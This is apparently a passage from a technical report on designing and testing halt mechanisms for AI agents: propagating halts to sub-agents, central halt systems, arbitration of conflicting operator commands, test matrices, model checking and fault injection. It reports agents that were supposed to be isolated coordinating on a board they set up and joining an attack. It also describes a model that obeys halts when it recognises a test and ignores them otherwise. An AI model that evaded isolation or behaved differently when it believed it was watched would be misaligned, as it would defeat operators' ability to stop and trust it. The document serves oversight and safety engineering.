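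Perez found no instrument in force that provides for halting an agent at several places at once, and proposes an interruption plan that binds everyone whose cooperation a stop requires. Voluntary cooperation can be fragile. Security firms, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in 2008, but one participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Adding places where an agent can be halted also gives impostors more places to send a false command, so each place needs its own check on who sent the command.

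### Halts that reach sub-agents

Many agents hand parts of their work to other agents. In an example from *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), agent A produces a financial report. It asks one agent to find company filings, another to extract the figures and a third to analyse them, then writes the summary. If someone halts only agent A, the other three may carry on.

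The simplest way to spread a halt is for each agent to pass it to the agents it started. Suppose each agent starts four others, down to three levels, for a total of 84 sub-agents. If each attempt to pass on the halt succeeds 99 per cent of the time, about two sub-agents will miss it on average. If one first-level agent fails to pass it on, the 20 sub-agents below it keep running.

A more reliable method is to route every sub-agent's tool calls through the same harness, which checks them against the holds on the original task. The sub-agents then don't need to receive the halt message. The harness should block new sub-agents before it lists the running ones, because one that starts during the listing could be missed and keep running. Any sub-agent on another company's servers needs permission that expires unless the harness renews it, so that the sub-agent stops even if the halt message never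 arrives.

Bengio and colleagues assign oversight of the whole chain to whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents. They cite Anthropic's limits on how far agents can delegate and how many can run at once, which also keep a halt manageable. But they leave for future work how to shut down sub-agents and background tasks when an agent retires. Tomašev and colleagues doubt that central oversight of large groups of agents will always be possible.

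A record of which agents started which others can also miss agents that find each other. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board they had set up themselves, and 700 joined the attack. Perez treats the shared software repository they used to communicate as another place where someone could have halted them.

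### OpenAI's central halt

OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a system that connects to every job running a model on the company's research infrastructure and can stop any of them. The system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. If Control Room itself fails, model output stops too.

That is fast for so many jobs, but it doesn't replace a local halt. In 35 seconds, the migration agent would copy 1,750 records and a warehouse robot would travel 52.5 metres. The limit also starts at the decision, so it doesn't include any time people spend noticing a problem and arguing about it.

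Stopping all output when Control Room fails prevents missed stops, but one fault could needlessly interrupt every research job. This is a reasonable choice for research, where an interrupted job can usually be run again, but it would be a poor choice for agents that keep a chemical plant stable.

OpenAI is also adopting the most-conservative-wins rule for the people who approve its training runs. Senior research leaders, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto a run, according to 卜's Chinese-language news article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. If nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

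### When software can't understand the command

The best argument for letting the model be the arbiter is that it interprets commands much better than ordinary software, which can compare two ranks but can't work out what "hang on, not those ones" means. People often give commands like this, and a harness that recognised only the word "halt" would miss many of them.

But interpreting a command and deciding whether to enforce it are separate jobs, and the designer can divide them:

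1. The harness attaches the sender's verified identity and rank to the message. The model cannot change either.
2. If the message might be an interrupt, the harness places a temporary hold, and the agent goes to its safe state.
3. A second model, which isn't doing the migration and has no task to finish, translates the message into a fixed form, such as "halt; billing records only".
4. The harness shows this reading to the sender, who confirms or corrects it.
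5. The harness applies the rule for choosing between commands and enforces the result.

The harness can use a simple word list alongside the second model in step 2 and place a hold if either detects an interrupt. If the list misses 20 per cent of interrupts, the model misses 5 per cent and their errors are independent, both will miss only 1 per cent. This will cause more false alarms, but most of the resulting holds will last only until the sender answers. For a robot near people, a physical button avoids these detection errors because its signal needs no interpretation.

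Harness-MU divides the work in a similar way. Its Mediator judges whether requests are compatible. For instance, a reply can't end with both "Yours sincerely" and "Best regards", but it can contain three bullet points and end with either. The software supplies the users' ranks, and the Mediator's prompt forbids it to change them. An arbiter for halt commands should enforce that restriction in code.

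Authority can be ambiguous too. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users don't capture unclear delegation or informal authority. If the head of operations writes "Dev's looking after this today", the harness can't determine whether Dev may now release holds or only answer questions. A model could draft an entry for the list of operators, with Dev's permissions and an expiry time, but the entry should take effect only after the head of operations confirms it.

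Some commands require continuing judgement, such as "stop if the new balances start to look wrong". The harness can enforce part of this by checking that the totals in the two databases match. For anything the harness can't measure, a model can monitor the work and place a hold if it detects a problem. Only an operator should be able to release that hold.

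## Testing an agent with conflicting interrupts

An arbiter that obeys Ben's halt in a demonstration may still fail to act on it when Chi speaks first or when the robot is lifting a load. These situations are rare in ordinary work, so testers have to create them deliberately.

### Building the test matrix

The tester first lists the factors that could change the outcome and the values each can take. For the warehouse robot, five factors are a reasonable start.

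| Factor | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's command | Halt, pause, reverse, continue, or nothing | 5 |
| Ben's command | The same five | 5 |
| Chi's command | The same five | 5 |
| Order of arrival | Every order of the three operators | 6 |
| Phase of the task | Driving in a clear aisle, lifting a load, pressing on a person (a padded dummy), stopped on a hold | 4 |

This gives 5 × 5 × 5 × 6 × 4 = 3,000 cases. Some are duplicates, because when an operator says nothing, several arrival orders produce the same test. Removing the duplicates leaves 1,972.

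The list still needs to include the time between commands. Three gaps would cover the main possibilities: 50 milliseconds, which is too short for one operator to react to another; one second, when the robot is still braking; and ten seconds, when it has stopped. Including all three raises the full count to 9,000.

The tester should write down the expected result of each case before running it, working from the written rule rather than the arbiter's code. Otherwise a bug in the code will turn up in the expected results too. Writing them down also exposes cases that the rule doesn't settle, which is much better than discovering them on the warehouse floor.

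Each run should end with the same sequence. Chi orders the robot to start, the operators release their holds one at a time, and Chi repeats the order after each release. Without these steps, the matrix would test stopping but not restarting.

### Covering combinations with fewer runs

If a simulator can run a thousand cases a second, all 9,000 take nine seconds, so there is no reason to leave any out. Running them on a real robot, at two minutes each, would take 300 hours.

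*Combinatorial testing* reduces the number of runs by covering every combination of values for any two factors (*pairwise* testing), or for any *t* factors (*t-way* testing), rather than every full combination. Fewer runs are needed because each one covers many pairs. For example, a run in which Ana orders a reverse, Ben orders a halt and Chi orders nothing while the robot is lifting a load covers six pairs, and more if order and timing are counted as factors.

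| What the tests cover | Runs needed | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of values | 30 | 1 hour |
| Every combination of three | At least 150 | 5 hours or more |
| Every combination of four | At least 750 | 25 hours or more |
| Everything | 9,000 | 300 hours |

The factors with the most values determine the minimum number of runs. Six arrival orders and five commands for Ana make 30 pairs, and each run can cover only one of them, so covering them all takes at least 30 runs. For this matrix, 30 runs are also enough.

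Empirical evidence supports this shortcut. According to *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards agency NIST, one or two factors cause most software failures, and all or nearly all failures involve at most six. Several studies found that testing every combination of four to six factors caught every fault that exhaustive testing had caught. NIST adds that this doesn't guarantee finding every defect, and that testing only pairs is not enough.

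Covering only pairs is especially inadequate for testing an arbiter. The three operators can combine their commands in 125 ways, and 30 runs can cover at most 30 of them. The untested combinations might include the case in which Ana orders a reverse, Chi orders the robot to continue and Ben says nothing. A tester should add such cases by hand, along with the three-way cycle of rank and nearness described earlier.

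NIST's evidence comes from conventional software, whose inputs are easy to list. A language model's mistakes may depend on how an operator words a halt command, and wording varies too much to reduce to a few test values.

### Properties to check on every run

Expected results catch a wrong outcome in a particular case. The tester should also check six properties that apply throughout the matrix:

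1. *A valid halt is never lost.* The agent reaches its safe state within the time limit, and the hold stays in force until someone entitled to release it does so.
2. *Arrival order doesn't matter where the rule says it shouldn't.* The tester runs the same commands in all six orders and compares the results. Order should still matter when one operator says "left" and then "no, right".
3. *Repeating a command changes nothing.*
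4. *Nothing restarts while a hold remains.*
5. *An unauthorised override has no effect.* The agent's movements and its list of operators are the same as if the message had never arrived.
6. *The arbiter reports the conflict.* Everyone involved learns which command took effect.

A robot that never moved could pass all six checks, so the tester needs a seventh to confirm that the agent does what its operator asked when no hold is in force and nobody objects. Yang and colleagues closed a similar loophole in their benchmark by giving empty replies no credit, even for prohibitions that such replies technically obey.

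### Proving the properties of a fixed arbiter

The matrix gives each operator one command per run, but in real conflicts each operator can send several. A *model checker* is a program that covers command sequences of any length by exploring every state a simplified model of the system can reach.

Suppose the model records who has a hold and whether the robot is moving, and treats stopping as instantaneous. Any of the three operators can order a halt or release one, and Chi can order a start, which makes seven possible events. The checker begins with a moving robot and no holds, tries all seven events, then does the same from each new state until it finds no more. With a correct arbiter it finds nine states, one with the robot moving and eight with it stopped, one for each possible set of holds. Checking 63 steps (9 × 7) therefore proves that the robot never moves during a hold, however many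 commands the operators give.

For the single "stopped" flag described earlier, the checker would produce a counterexample: Ana halts, Ben halts, Ana releases, Chi starts. A programmer can replay those four steps to see the bug.

Halder, Proença and colleagues checked the software of a real robot, the Kobuki, in *Formal Verification of ROS-based Robotic Applications using Timed-Automata*. The robot's arbiter follows the rank rule, with commands from a safety controller outranking those from a program that makes the robot wander. Their model includes clocks, so the checker could account for how often the software reads its messages and how long it takes to process them.

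One study found that a controller could miss safety messages, such as a warning that a wheel had dropped, because each new message replaces the oldest when a queue is full. With room for 12 messages in each queue, none of the three queues overflowed if processing took one to two time units, but all of them could overflow if it took four to five. A halt command in a shared queue could be lost the same way if a dozen routine position updates arrived after it, so halts should have their own queue.

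The wandering program had the opposite problem. If the safety controller sent messages often enough, lower-ranked commands might never reach the motor. That is acceptable when the higher-ranked command is a halt, but it would be a fault if Chi's console kept resending an old route and blocked everyone else's commands.

Halder and colleagues extracted the queue sizes and timings from the robot's code by hand, so a mistake in that step or a later change to the code would mean that their proof didn't describe the actual robot. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) avoids this problem by using a safety monitor written in Lean, a language that can both run definitions and check proofs about them. The monitor sorts each situation into one of four risk levels, then chooses between continuing, slowing down, a protective stop and an emergency stop. Rashid proved that further safety violations never lower the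 risk level and that the monitor chooses the least restrictive action its policy permits. The second result rules out a robot that never moves. In an emergency, the policy permits only the emergency stop.

Even this proof assumes that the sensor readings are correct and that the designer chose sensible thresholds. A model can also omit important details. *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* (2022) describes a robot cell in which a laser scanner stops the robot when a worker comes close, unless somebody has started it in an override mode. The formal model specifies when the safety stop can occur but not how long the robot takes to stop, which may determine whether a heavy robot hurts anyone. The paper pairs the model with a simulation.

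### Sampling a language model

Nobody can check a language model this way, because it has too many internal states and may answer the same prompt differently each time. Testers have to run the same case repeatedly and estimate how often it fails. Laddha and colleagues sent most of their trials three times, which is enough for averages over a thousand scenarios but too few to estimate the failure rate in any one of them reliably. A model that ignores a particular halt 10 per cent of the time would still obey it in all three trials 73 per cent of the time (0.9³).

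If the tester sees no failures at all, the *rule of three* gives an upper limit on the failure rate. Let p be the true rate and n the number of independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n.

If an agent has no failures in 3,000 trials, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. A single failure raises that limit to about 0.16 per cent. The tester would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to be equally confident that the rate is below one in 100,000.

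A missed-halt rate of 0.1 per cent would mean one missed stop every 100 days, on average, in a warehouse with ten halts a day. That would be hard to accept for a robot that can pin people, and it is another reason to let ordinary software enforce the halt.

The limit also depends on the trials being independent. If the tester writes 30 versions of a halt and runs each 100 times, the 3,000 trials show how the model treats those 30 wordings. For untested wordings, the tester has closer to 30 trials, and the limit on the failure rate is about 10 per cent. Running each of the 3,000 cases in the matrix once gives a limit on the average failure rate, but one dangerous case could fail half the time and still pass its only trial.

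Laddha and colleagues looked for further patterns in one random half of their scenarios, then tested those patterns on the other half. Developers of an arbiter can take the same precaution. If they keep adjusting the prompt until every test passes, they need cases they haven't seen to find out whether the agent has improved. They also need to repeat the tests whenever they change the model.

### What to measure

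A single pass rate would hide whether an agent tends to stop too much or too little. Six measures give a fuller picture.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Time to safe state | Time from the operator's first halt until the agent is in its safe state |
| Missed stops | Share of runs with a valid halt in which the agent did not reach the safe state in time |
| Needless stops | Share of runs in which the agent should have carried on but stopped |
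| Wrong winner | Share of conflicts in which the agent did something other than what the rule requires |
| Disclosure | Share of conflicts in which every operator whose command lost received a correct notice |
| Damage left behind | People still trapped, records half written, jobs still scheduled, and the time needed to repair them |

The clock for the first measure should start when Ben presses the button, because starting it when the arbiter receives the message leaves out the network delay. The tester should report the slowest run as well as the average. If 99 stops take half a second and one takes 30 seconds, the average is 0.8 seconds, which is within a two-second limit even though one stop exceeded it.

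The "wrong winner" count should cover more than which operator the agent obeyed. Laddha and colleagues also recorded replies that followed two instructions at once, did something nobody had asked for, or took no action. The count should likewise include runs in which the agent obeys neither Ben nor Chi.

To measure the damage an interrupt causes, the tester has to know what would have happened without it. Zou and colleagues paired each interrupted web task with an uninterrupted run of the same task. When the user added a requirement midway, one to five of the 165 tasks, depending on the model, succeeded without the interruption and failed with it. Without the paired runs, these tasks would have been hard to tell from ones the model couldn't do anyway.

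### Delayed, duplicated, forged and lost commands

In the tests so far, every message arrives intact. In *fault injection*, the tester deliberately breaks something and watches how the system responds. The draft revision of ISO 13849-2, part of the main standard for the safety controls of machines, lists eight communication errors. Under the draft, designers can't assume that any of them will never happen. The following warehouse tests are based on these errors.

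| Error | Test | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Change part of Ben's halt on its way | The arbiter detects the damage and stops the robot or asks for the message again |
| Repetition | Deliver Ana's release twice | Ben's hold stays in force |
| Wrong sequence | Deliver Chi's older route after the newer one | The robot keeps to the newer route |
| Loss | Drop Ben's halt | Ben's device gets no confirmation, resends the halt and warns him |
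| Delay | Hold back an order to move for five seconds, then do the same with a halt | The arbiter rejects the order to move and obeys the halt |
| Insertion | Add a command from an unregistered device | It has no effect |
| Masquerade | Send "continue" from another account under Chi's name | It has no effect |
| Wrong address | Deliver robot 4's halt to robot 5 | Ben learns that robot 4 has not confirmed it |

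The lost-halt test checks whether Ben finds out that his halt never arrived, because no arbiter can act on a message it doesn't receive. If the robot needs a regular signal from Ben's device to keep moving, the tester should also cut that signal and time how long the robot takes to stop.

A tester can add faults to the matrix as another factor. If its values are eight faults and "no fault", full coverage grows to 81,000 runs, but pairwise coverage needs only about 54. Testers with a fast simulator should also try two faults together, such as a delayed halt and a repeated order to continue.

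### Interrupts during a tool call

An interrupt is hardest to test while an agent is waiting for a tool, because the agent may not know how far the tool has got. The tester therefore has to control exactly when the halt arrives. Zou and colleagues first ran each task to the end, counted the actions, and then interrupted a replay after a fixed share of them, 60 per cent by default. This makes long and short tasks comparable, but it would often miss the gap between the migration's two writes. If that gap lasts 2 of the 20 milliseconds spent on each record, a randomly timed halt has a one in ten chance of falling inside it. A better test pauses the tool after the first write, sends the halt, and then lets the tool continue.

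A test may also give the wrong score if it delivers interrupts differently from the product. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) compared two ways of giving a model new information while it was reasoning. When both came with guidance, adding a user message worked slightly worse than inserting the information into the model's own reasoning.

Cancelling the call doesn't guarantee that the tool stops. Under the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, a cancellation may arrive after the tool has finished, and the tool may ignore it if it can't stop or doesn't recognise the request. The sender should then ignore any result that comes back late. This keeps late results out of the conversation, but a harness that ignores the result may record the write as cancelled when the database has changed.

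Messages can also arrive out of order. The documentation for Model Context Protocol's Ruby library notes that, over a web connection, a request and its cancellation may overlap on the network. If the cancellation arrives first, the tool ignores it because it doesn't recognise the request, then receives the request and runs it to the end. Testers should produce this order on purpose.

A cancelled call can also leave work partly done. Agent Client Protocol (2026), which links coding agents to editors, lets a cancelled request return either a partial result or an error. After every test, the tester should check the database to see which writes took effect, since neither the agent's account nor the tool's reply is reliable evidence.

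### How engineers validate emergency stops

Machine builders have a formal procedure for much of this. The validation requirements moved from ISO 13849-2 to ISO 13849-1 in 2023, while Part 2 keeps the lists of faults and design principles. ISO is still consulting its members on a new Part 2 to replace the 2012 edition.

The procedure starts with a specification. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), by the German accident insurers' association, the specification must state what triggers each safety function, how the machine must respond and how quickly it must reach the safe state. It must also cover loss of power, the conditions for restarting, and which function has priority if two are active at once and call for conflicting responses, so a designer can't complete it without choosing a rule for conflicts.

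Validation then follows a written plan and combines analysis with testing. Every safety function needs at least a functional test. Becker's *EN ISO 13849-1 validation* adds fault injection to show how the controls behave when a part fails. TÜV Rheinland, a testing company, says the person who validates the controls should be independent of the person who designed them.

For the red button on the warehouse robot, a functional test could take six steps:

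1. Load the robot to its maximum weight, drive it at full speed and press the button. Measure the time and distance to standstill, and repeat this for every button and operating mode.
2. With the button latched, order a start from every control station. The robot must not move.
3. Release the button. The robot must stay still until somebody gives a new start command.
4. If there is a separate reset button, tape it down and press the emergency stop again. The stop must stay in force, because the standard requires a change in the reset signal and a permanent signal isn't one.
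5. Disconnect a wire, a sensor and the power supply in turn, and repeat the earlier steps.
6. Have Chi order the robot to continue while Ana presses the button.

Some machines must also keep testing themselves in use. DGUV reports that a design with one control channel and separate test equipment must run self-tests at least 100 times as often as people need the safety function. The exception is a test that runs when the safety function is needed and still prevents the hazard. Without that exception, a robot that operators stop ten times a day needs at least 1,000 self-tests a day, or about one every 86 seconds.

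These methods suit the button, the wiring and a fixed arbiter, but not yet a language model, because the standard has no specific requirements for AI, as both DGUV and TÜV Rheinland point out. A builder can still use them to validate the stop if the model is kept out of the path between the button and the brakes.

### When the agent recognises the test

All the statistics depend on the agent behaving the same way in tests as in real use. A fixed arbiter will, because it cannot tell the two apart. A language model might recognize a test from invented customer names or an implausibly convenient emergency, and behave differently.

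Suppose a model ignores 1 per cent of halts in normal use but obeys every halt when it recognises a test. If a tester runs 3,000 trials and the model recognises 90 per cent of them, only 300 show its normal behaviour. The tester should then expect three failures, which gives a measured rate of 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the true rate. If the model recognises 99 per cent, only 30 trials show its normal behaviour, and there is a 74 per cent chance that the tester sees no failures. In that case the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1 per cent, though the true rate is ten times higher.

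Testers can make it harder for the agent to recognise a test by replaying real tasks, with real tools and messages that operators sent. They can also hold unannounced drills during ordinary work, at moments when a needless stop would do little harm, and compare the results with those from the laboratory. If the agent obeys halts less often in the drills, the laboratory results overstate how often it obeys. If the results are similar, the agent may still have recognised both as tests.

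A more useful test checks whether the halt works without the model's cooperation. The tester replaces the model with a simple program that ignores every halt and keeps calling every tool it can reach. If that program can't write anything after the halt except the one permitted step, the harness will also block the same calls from a model, whether or not the model has recognised a test. A capable model might still find a route that the program didn't try, so the tester should also have a second model try to get past the hold, in a copy of the system where success would do no harm.
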